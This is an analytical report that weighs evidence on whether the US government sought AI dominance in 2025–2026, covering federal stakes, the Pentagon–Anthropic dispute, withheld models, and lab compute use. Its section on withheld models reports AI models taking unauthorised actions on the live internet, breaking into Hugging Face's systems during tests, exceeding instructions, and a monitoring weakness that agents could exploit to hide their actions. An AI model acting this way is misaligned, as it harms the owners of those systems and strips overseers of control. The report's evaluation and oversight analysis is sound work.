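President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, the first large federal AI programme of the period, and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

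A foreign analyst would notice that the same department builds American nuclear warheads, and that a platform for automating science could help to automate AI research. But the order gave officials no say over how the companies trained their own models or who could buy them. It also openly named its fields of interest, including biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. Industrial policy explains nearly all of the order. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of a bid for dominance, since politicians have compared expensive programmes to it for decades and the original, unlike this programme, was secret.

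### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded an end to such limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement on 26 February that officials had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. He said they had also threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. He pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

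The government carried out the first threat, and Anthropic sued. That summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon over a separate designation made under a different rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

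The dispute shows that the Pentagon will not let a supplier decide how it uses AI, and that it was prepared to threaten legal compulsion. The threat deserves some weight because the workshop thought legal compulsion was the least likely form of government control. But officials wanted to force the supplier to change its conditions of use, and there is no sign that they wanted to direct the training.

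The outcome is hard to reconcile with a bid for dominance. A state gathering its best laboratories into one effort would want to keep Anthropic, but the United States pushed it out. The aim may have been to scare the other laboratories into complying, which would make sense whether or not the government was seeking dominance.

Precaution, the Pentagon's own explanation, fits the appeals court's reading. The California ruling points to domestic politics, which the four benign explanations leave out. A president may reward or punish a company because of a quarrel, a friendship or an approaching election, and an analyst who omits this possibility will mistake such motives for strategy. Heuer's procedure needs a complete set of hypotheses, so a list for the United States should include domestic politics.

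### Talk of public shares

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a "partnership". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects the remark with discontent among Trump's supporters and with similar ideas from Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist. In July reports appeared that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of his company. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, he also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a public fund, so that Americans could share in the profits.

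Officials disagreed about whether the government should own part of the AI companies. When an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on 16 September, he replied, "I hope not," according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Trump later told TIME that he might pursue government ownership. By early December, no government purchase of shares in a frontier laboratory had become public.

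If one does, the analyst should compare it with the administration's other investments. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports a count of federal stakes acquired during Trump's second term by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The stakes include about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, shares in mining companies, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the government veto some decisions. The government may well buy into OpenAI for the same reasons it bought into lithium mines and magnet makers. The Intel stake came without a seat on the board, and a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI on similar terms would let officials collect dividends but not decide what the company trained.

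Companies may also want the state as a shareholder. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, claimed in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to talk about government intervention in order to shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) notes that neither Amodei nor Altman had spoken of nationalisation. Karp sells software to the same government and is not neutral, but his explanation is plausible, because a company facing expensive lawsuits has a commercial reason to give its regulator a share of the profits.

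### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. They promised internal controls and outside audits. The promises are voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding".

A foreign analyst who had read Aschenbrenner would remember that he also expected laboratories to join the national project "voluntarily." The signing showed that the president could bring fierce competitors into one room. But outside auditors would be an odd addition to a project about to become secret. The natural explanation is precaution, along with the companies' wish to avoid stricter rules.

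Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and made Michael one of its leaders. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high."

On its face this looks more like a bid than anything else in the American record. The country's intelligence chief and the Pentagon's technology chief now help to lead a body whose stated purpose is to stay ahead in superintelligence. The details are more ordinary. The other leaders that Trump named are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, and the head of the government's personnel office. Clayton is a corporate lawyer with no background in technology. Cybernews'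 *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the group will consult consumers and religious organisations, review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and report within 120 days on risks, opportunities and the federal role. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

Being first is also a weaker aim than dominance. A country can lead for years without making its lead permanent, and most governments that can afford to lead in a technology say they want to. The Force is consistent with a mixture of industrial policy and precaution. Its report, due around the beginning of February 2027, will be better evidence of its purpose than its name is. A recommendation to train models jointly with the laboratories, or to give the state first use of the models, would be much stronger evidence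 of a bid for dominance than another promise to win.

### Nvidia's chief executive

The government also put pressure on the management of Intel, which makes chips and is not a frontier laboratory. On 7 August 2025, President Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump on 11 August and kept his job. On 22 August, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

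IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* gives the sequence of events from company filings and announcements. On 17 November the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. On 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, after senior officials had assured them that his return posed no risk to national security. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

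This is strong evidence that the White House can influence who runs a critical AI company without owning any of it. Trump also said Huang was essential to staying ahead of China. But an administration preparing a secret bid would be unlikely to press for an executive's return during a counter-intelligence inquiry. There were also more immediate reasons for the intervention. Nvidia's troubles had helped pull down the stock market, and its shares rose by 31 per cent on the day it announced the decision. Huang and Trump are friends, and Trump owned tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House denied any conflict of interest and said that outside institutions managed his investments.

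Trump then said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia as well. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected that the company did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Trump worried about accusations of insider trading. As of 1 December he had not raised the idea with the company.

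In the same month Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. Chips kept at home would be easier for a state to commandeer, and Aschenbrenner wants the largest clusters on American soil partly for security. But Trump drew a comparison with the loss of chip factories to other countries, a standard argument for industrial policy. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that he had not yet told his staff about the policy, and nobody knew how the government would enforce it.

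### Whether this is partial nationalisation

Those who think partial nationalisation is under way can point out that the government can control a company without owning it. In less than a year it expelled a laboratory from defence work for refusing its terms, put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy and changed the mind of Nvidia's board. Companies that have seen this happen to others may do what officials want without being asked. Aschenbrenner expected the state to take charge through contracts and pressure, so the lack of a nationalisation law does not count against his prediction.

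One argument that the government's actions are industrial policy and ordinary regulation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete, raise private money and sell to the public. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won one of its two cases, and kept building models while the government was trying to drive away its military customers. As far as outsiders can tell, the government meets neither of the workshop's two conditions at any frontier laboratory: deciding when training starts and stops, and acquiring the finished models to use without restriction.

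The actions also show little sign of a common plan. Tad DeHaven, the Cato analyst who studies the federal stakes, calls them "ad hoc" and "completely improvised". One senior official publicly opposed the purchases the president was considering, and another objected to the Nvidia stake. A chaotic administration could still gain control of the laboratories without planning to, but that would not be a bid for dominance, which is deliberate by definition.

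Trade with China provides some of the best evidence against a bid. A January 2026 rule lets Washington license sales of certain AI chips to China, case by case, in return for a share of the proceeds. A state seeking an irreversible lead would lose a great deal by selling its main rival the hardware to catch up, so the sales are reassuring. They would be less so if the permitted chips were too weak to matter, or if officials expected the race to end before the chips were of much use.

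On balance, the second case is stronger. The government has gained influence over AI companies and used it erratically, but influence over a company's customers or its choice of chief executive falls well short of directing its research.

### The parts of nationalisation

"Nationalisation" is too broad for an indicator list, because a government can carry out some parts of it without the others. Analysts would do better to watch the parts separately.

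| Part | What outsiders could observe | Position in the United States, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Share purchases, special voting rights | Stakes in 41 companies, no known stake in a frontier laboratory |
| Appointment of managers | Officials choosing executives or directors | Pressure at Nvidia, none known at a frontier laboratory |
| Merger of laboratories | Joint teams, shared data centres, exemptions from competition law | None |
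| Exclusive state access | New models that only government agencies may use | None known |
| Secret budgets | Large spending without a public account | None known |
| End to civilian sales | Cancelled products, new models that customers cannot buy | None |

Ownership is the most visible part of government control and probably the least informative. A state can own shares in a company without directing its managers, as with Intel, and it doesn't need shares to get what it wants from a company, as with Nvidia. A golden share in a laboratory would deserve more attention, particularly if it let officials veto the release of models or the use of computing power.

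A government official serving as chief executive would be better evidence of a bid for dominance than a government shareholding. Governments sometimes replace managers for benign reasons, such as a serious security failure, so the analyst should check what the new managers control. Someone appointed to run the security department is there to stop theft. Authority over the research programme and computing power is more significant, because whoever holds it can direct the whole laboratory toward a state objective.

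Rival laboratories have strong commercial reasons to stay apart, and competition law would normally stop the largest from combining. If the government waived the law and moved their researchers into one building, commercial advantage would no longer be a good explanation, but precaution still might be. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The government might also merge the laboratories after a theft, or because it believed China was about to overtake them all. Based on the workshop's figure of 14 per cent for a consortium, such a merger seems unusual but not extraordinary.

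Exclusive state access is a more direct sign of intent to seek dominance. A cautious government might keep a dangerous model from the public, but it would normally want electricity companies, banks and software makers to use it to fix their weaknesses. Shutting them out weakens defence at home and makes more sense if the state wants to surprise someone abroad. However, outsiders may not know the model exists.

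A secret budget is weaker evidence of a bid for dominance than it may seem, because armed forces fund much ordinary work in secret. Governments can also hide only so much spending. The whole national intelligence programme cost $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, so the trillion-dollar data centre that Aschenbrenner imagines could not be hidden in its budget. A smaller project could be, especially if companies had already built the data centres with their own money. The workshop participant who thought a consortium might need coordination more than public funds made a similar point.

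An end to civilian sales would be the hardest sign to explain as ordinary AI progress. Customers would notice within days, and the companies would lose the income that pays for their research, so the government would have to replace it or let them shrink. Halting sales of one dangerous product would be an ordinary precaution, but there would be few innocent reasons for several laboratories to stop selling all their new models if no accident or theft had prompted it. Many bids for dominance would never produce this sign, because sales bring in money and provide cover. Aschenbrenner also expects private companies to pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over.

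New managers, a merger and restricted access are not independent signs. Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories may well be what prompts the government to act, and fear after such a discovery could lead to all three steps within a few weeks. An analyst should then treat them as one piece of evidence, as with the guards outside American bases in 1983.

### Countries where state direction is normal

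A government takeover of a laboratory would be weaker evidence of a bid for dominance in some countries than in others. Suppose 90 per cent of such bids would put a government representative on the laboratory's board. If 5 per cent of comparable companies have such a director anyway, the likelihood ratio is 18, and finding one raises the probability of a bid from 2 per cent to about 27 per cent. If 90 per cent have one anyway, the ratio is 1 and finding one leaves the probability unchanged. China, where the ruling party has long kept committees inside private companies, is much closer to the second case.

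An analyst watching China has to look for a departure from what is usual there, such as a forced merger of companies that the state had encouraged to compete. An analyst who applied the American standard to China would raise a false alarm almost every time, while one who applied the Chinese standard to the United States could miss a real change, because a director from the Pentagon would look normal.

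The American standard is changing. Earlier administrations mostly took stakes in private companies during wars and crises, with the approval of Congress. A federal stake in a leading technology company would have been startling in 2024, but by 2026 it would be one more on a list of 41. Such a stake has therefore lost much of its value as an indicator in the United States, even though a bid for dominance would look the same as before. The indicator could recover some of that value after January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and, DeHaven expects, begin to investigate the existing stakes. Officials would then have to give a better reason, in public, for buying into a laboratory.

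### Rating

The table's first row uses the workshop's definition of a government-led project, and each of the other rows covers one part of that definition. All the rows apply to the United States.

| Indication | Probability if there is a bid | Probability under the strongest benign explanation | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government directs the training of a frontier model and acquires it | High | Medium (precaution) | Medium |
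| The government buys a minority stake in a laboratory | Medium | Medium (industrial policy) | High |
| Officials choose the managers who direct a laboratory's research | Medium | Low (precaution) | Medium |
| Rival laboratories merge into one government project | Medium | Low (precaution) | High |
| Only government agencies may use the newest models | High | Low (precaution) | Low |
| Secret budgets pay for training a frontier model | High | Medium (precaution) | Low |
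| Several laboratories end civilian sales of new models, with no accident or theft beforehand | Low | Very low (precaution) | High |

With the same values for medium and low as before, a merger would raise an initial estimate of 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. Using the workshop's figure for a consortium would raise it to about 7 per cent. For an end to civilian sales, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02 give a ratio of 10 and an estimate of about 17 per cent. By early December 2026 the public record contained none of the seven indications, and the chip sales to China would, if anything, lower the estimate.

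## Withheld models and tightened security: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Two of the signs on the list appeared several times in 2026, although a third, a US government takeover of a frontier laboratory, did not. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld some of their most capable models from the public, and both abruptly tightened their security. Both companies said they did this for safety, but a foreign analyst could not simply accept that, because a state making a bid for dominance would probably have its laboratories give the same reason.

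### The sequence of events

Most of the dates come from the companies' own announcements. Anthropic described its restricted model in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and its pauses and staff moves in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

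Much of what happened followed from incidents in which models got into outside computer systems without permission during security tests. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside organisations could check some of the companies' claims: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits.

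| Date (2026) | What an outsider could see that day | Stated reason | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations, with no general release planned | Attackers could use its skill at finding software flaws | Software maintainers had fixed some of the flaws it found |
| 7 August | OpenAI tightens controls on Astra, an unreleased model, and stops internal work that does not meet them | Astra may have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability | None that day |
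| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident | METR's review of the incident, by the end of August |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses pauses in testing and training, and the earlier move of about 150 engineers | Incidents during tests; growing danger of theft | The UK institute had reported one incident on 4 August |
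| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra, with its advanced cyber features limited to a few testers | Customers could misuse those features | None that day |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent reached the internet; the new model exceeded its instructions | METR and Redwood reported weak internal controls on 22 October |
| 5 November | OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers | Attackers could misuse it | Mozilla rated 81 of the flaws it found as high severity |
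| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model and pauses general release of new advanced models | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | Press reports of staff fears, six days earlier |

Outsiders learned of some steps days or months after the companies took them. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company's September pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. Anthropic began its security drive in early April and described it almost five months later. An analyst who dated the drive to 31 August would naturally have mistaken it for a response to the July incidents.

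### How much a stated reason should count

A developer's citing safety as its reason for withholding a model is, by itself, very weak evidence about whether a state is making a bid for dominance. Suppose that 80 per cent of states making a bid would have a laboratory cite safety when it withheld a model, and that 95 per cent of innocent developers would also cite it. The likelihood ratio is about 0.84, which lowers an initial estimate of the probability of a bid from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

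A confirmed explanation makes more difference. In the earlier example, tightened security raised the estimate from 2 to 3 per cent. But once the analyst knows that a laboratory's models have just broken into another company's systems, the laboratory is nearly certain to tighten security whether or not it is bidding for dominance. The likelihood ratio falls to about one, and the estimate stays at 2 per cent. The extra guards at American bases in 1983 had the same kind of explanation.

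But a confirmed incident only removes the suspicion that the clampdown would otherwise arouse. It does not lower the estimated probability of a bid below its starting point, because a laboratory working on a bid would have accidents too, perhaps more if it was in a hurry. The analyst can go below that point only with evidence that would be unlikely if the laboratory were making a bid.

An analyst can also compare a company's stated reason with what it does. A company that fears customers will misuse a model should restrict their access but has no reason to slow its own use. One worried about theft should protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. A company that fears losing control of its model has to restrict internal use as well. If its own researchers still use the model freely, it is not acting on its stated reason.

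OpenAI's account of its actions in August passes this test. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work separately. A significant number of Astra's workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI acknowledged that a misaligned model could do harm during internal development as well as after release.

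Anthropic's measures also matched the reasons it gave for them. The April drive reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, as a company worried about theft would. In August, Anthropic concentrated on test environments, where the incidents had happened.

Both accounts come from the companies, and outsiders could not confirm that any particular training run had stopped. OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models "intended for deployment". Read literally, the pause might not have covered models meant only for internal use, but the phrase was probably just loose, since OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run.

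OpenAI published rules for this situation well before it arose. Its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Anthropic also publishes security goals in advance, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

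A clampdown that follows a published rule is less suspicious than one without any precedent. The rule is still weak evidence, because OpenAI itself decides when a model has met its threshold.

An analyst learns almost nothing about intent from a security measure that fits every explanation. For example, others harvest data from Claude to train imitations, and in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount they obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. It worried that the imitations lacked safeguards, and noted that copying had helped overseas laboratories keep pace with American ones. Stopping the copying would make AI safer, protect Anthropic's revenue and widen America's lead over China.

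### What outside evaluators added

The most useful outside evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5, a restricted successor to Mythos Preview, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

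The report confirmed that the danger was real and revealed that an American company had let a foreign government's agency use one of its most capable models with the cyber protections off. A state that wanted to keep the model as a secret weapon would be very unlikely to allow that. If such access would occur in one in ten cases with a bid for dominance and four in ten without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and an estimated 2 per cent probability of a bid falls to about 0.5 per cent.

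Those figures would suit an analyst in Paris better than one in Beijing, who might suspect that Britain, a close American ally, was part of the same bid. That analyst might put the chance of access at 35 per cent if there was a bid, which leaves the estimate at about 1.8 per cent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Anthropic also lists among its outside evaluators, would reassure Beijing even less because it is part of the government whose intentions are in question.

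METR is independent of both governments. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by 1 September OpenAI had published METR's review of the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic was planning its own review with METR. On 22 October METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

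These findings are more convincing than praise would have been because they embarrassed the company that gave the reviewers access. They also make the stated reason for the clampdown credible by showing that the controls needed repair.

Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous or that a laboratory's security is poor. They do not normally investigate whether an intelligence agency has first use of the model, and the laboratory usually decides what they may see. Dario Amodei has proposed giving evaluators employee-level access. Such evaluators would be more likely to notice officials directing the work, so a laboratory that admitted them would provide stronger evidence that this was not happening than one that only submitted models for testing. The White House Accord's promise of outside audits might eventually help, depending on what the auditors may inspect.

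Employees are another source of evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people who said that the gap between the models' power and human control was widening. A fuller summary, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, adds that some staff feared executives would put profits before safety. The sources are anonymous, so their claims are hard to check. But a cover story would be hard to coordinate among that many people at rival companies, and the motive some of them suspected was commercial.

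### Repairing flaws and releasing models

Another check is whether laboratories report the previously unknown software flaws that the withheld models found. An attacker can use such a flaw only until someone repairs it, so a state preparing a surprise cyberattack would want its laboratories to find flaws and keep them secret. Reporting them to the software's maintainers is evidence against such preparation, because the repairs would deprive the state of a means of attack.

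Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The maintainers had already fixed it after Anthropic reported it. For many flaws not yet fixed, the company published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the text hasn't changed.

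This evidence did not settle whether the restriction was necessary. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted it on the day of the announcement. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated tools or said how often it reported flaws that were not there. She also objected that withholding the model kept independent experts from checking the claims used to justify the decision. That objection is serious, but the repaired flaws show that there was a real danger.

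According to OpenAI figures in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers. These numbers may count different things, and OpenAI may have been reporting the worst flaws first. Still, an analyst should ask what happened to the rest, because a stock of unreported flaws would be valuable to a state.

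Most of the withheld models, or closely related ones, soon reached paying customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5 but passes high-risk requests to an older model. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after saying it might be Critical. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

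A state hiding a capability would not normally sell it to the public within two months. However, the companies released their models without the advanced cyber features, which are the most useful to an attacker. Selling Astra to people who build spreadsheets does not make it harder for a government to use the restricted version against a power grid. The releases are therefore good evidence against a plan to monopolise AI in general, but weaker evidence against a cyber operation. Dozens of private companies use the restricted features to repair their own software, which is some further evidence against such an operation.

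### What the pauses cost

A state racing for an irreversible lead should be reluctant to pause, because pausing takes time and money. OpenAI said its August measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the lost time presumably hurt it more.

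Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Anthropic's six-week delay in November would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If the United States were making its bid for dominance through Anthropic, it would be unlikely to want to give up that much. The delay is less informative if the bid is being made through another laboratory, so an analyst should check whether the others are slowing down too.

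Caution may also have been good for business. Fortune noted in early September that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public when they paused training, and investors might prefer a company that seems in control of its models. Calling a model too dangerous for general release also advertises its power. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, and restricting the best tool to approved customers could make it more desirable. A shortage of chips could also have contributed in April. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the model was expensive to run.

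These motives make it harder to judge how sincere the companies were about safety. They do not make a bid for dominance more likely, because they are further innocent explanations for the same steps.

### The delay without an incident

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the hardest to assess. In an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei said that the company had postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, from November to January, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Outsiders therefore had no event to investigate, whereas the UK institute and METR had one in the summer.

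Some of the accompanying measures would suit a secret project, and an analyst using a RYAN-style list could have marked several indicators as present that day. Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It was also replacing outside software with its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had paused general release of new advanced models, although existing ones remained on sale.

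Other measures would hinder a bid for dominance. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. A state counting on a compounding lead would not want even that short a delay. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block internal training and deployment, not just commercial releases.

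The call for legislation is weak evidence of precaution, because making it takes little effort and a law that burdens rivals might benefit Anthropic. The waiting period would be better evidence if an outsider could verify it. Preventing theft is a plausible reason for the restricted clusters, particularly as Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Precaution therefore seems the best explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than it was in August.

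Better evidence should arrive in 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic's explanation will look stronger if it keeps postponing pre-training, admits evaluators and eventually releases what it has withheld, and weaker if it starts pre-training on time but stops releasing models and ends outside testing.

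### Signs that would have pointed to a bid

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the summer incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them, having asked the testers to isolate the models better and monitor them in real time. Closing a laboratory to outside evaluators would be worrying, and this was a brief, limited version of that, but an analyst who raised the alarm in the first week would have been wrong. A closure that lasted for months after the laboratory had repaired its systems would be much harder to explain as precaution.

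Another warning sign would be a government agency using a model operationally while the developer withheld it from the public on safety grounds. No government agency was among the launch partners for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic said it had discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. That phrase is uncomfortably close to the language of a bid for dominance, but Anthropic was appealing in public to a government with which it was in dispute, and a company's argument for a national lead does not show what the government has decided.

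OpenAI promised to let government agencies test Astra. Such tests are a normal precaution, but officials also learn from them what the model can do. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a safety test from a trial for military use. A contract, a dedicated computing cluster or a military unit trained to operate the model would be clearer evidence of military use.

The restrictions might also have hidden faster research at the laboratories. In August OpenAI cited "rapid progress in our internal research", though as a reason for slowing down. In November a mathematician who had help from an unreleased version of Claude presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem dating from 1859. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library said they had verified the proof. The companies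 clearly had stronger models than they were selling, but they were also advertising the results.

Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though neither company had announced such a policy. If one did, the analyst would need to know how much computing power it was giving those models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The same objection would apply to a laboratory that withheld a model for fear of losing control and then used it to speed up its own research.

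### Rating

The first two rows below rate the original indicators. The others rate the versions that would have been more informative in 2026.

| Indication | Probability if there is a bid | Probability under the strongest benign explanation | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer withholds its strongest model for some months | High | High (precaution) | Medium |
| A laboratory suddenly tightens its security | High | High (precaution) | Medium |
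| A laboratory ends outside testing and does not restore it after making repairs | Medium | Low (commercial advantage) | Medium |
| A laboratory's models keep finding serious software flaws, but it stops reporting them to maintainers | Medium | Low (shortage) | Low |

Visibility is only medium in the first two rows because outsiders mostly depended on what the companies chose to disclose. In the last row, the shortage is of staff to check the findings and send them on. Visibility there is low because maintainers would notice the reports had stopped but could not tell whether the laboratory was still finding flaws.

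With the same values for medium and low as before, either of the last two signs would raise the initial estimate from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. Neither had appeared by early December 2026, while the original two indicators had appeared several times and barely changed the estimate.

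## Computing power kept for internal use: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024–2026

A laboratory that withholds a model from its customers can still use it for its own research. How much the model helps depends on how many chips it runs on. On a few hundred it would save some programmers time, but on a few hundred thousand it might do most of the research. A state counting on a compounding lead would therefore want its laboratory to shift chips from serving customers to running models that do research. Outsiders can estimate roughly how many chips a laboratory has, but they have little evidence of how it uses them.

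### What the chips do

A frontier laboratory divides its chips among four main uses. It uses some to answer customers' requests and some for final training runs, which produce the models it releases. Others run experiments, which test ideas on a smaller scale before the laboratory commits to a long run. The rest run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for the laboratory's own work, such as writing code and analysing results.

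An AI company earns income only from the chips it uses to serve customers. It gives up some of that income when it uses chips to build a better model, which it hopes to sell later. A state making a bid for dominance would care less about sales and more about the speed of research, so it would give more chips to AI agents and the experiments they design than a company would find profitable.

A switch from serving customers to running agents internally would be easy to hide. In both cases a trained model reads text and produces more of it, so the same chips can do either job. The laboratory would only have to change how its software assigns work to them.

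### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their chips

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate that OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 was about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for serving users. Serving users therefore took about 26 per cent of the total. The estimate is rough because the documents included projections for the last quarter, and the total leaves out whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models, and the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research.

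In 2025 OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

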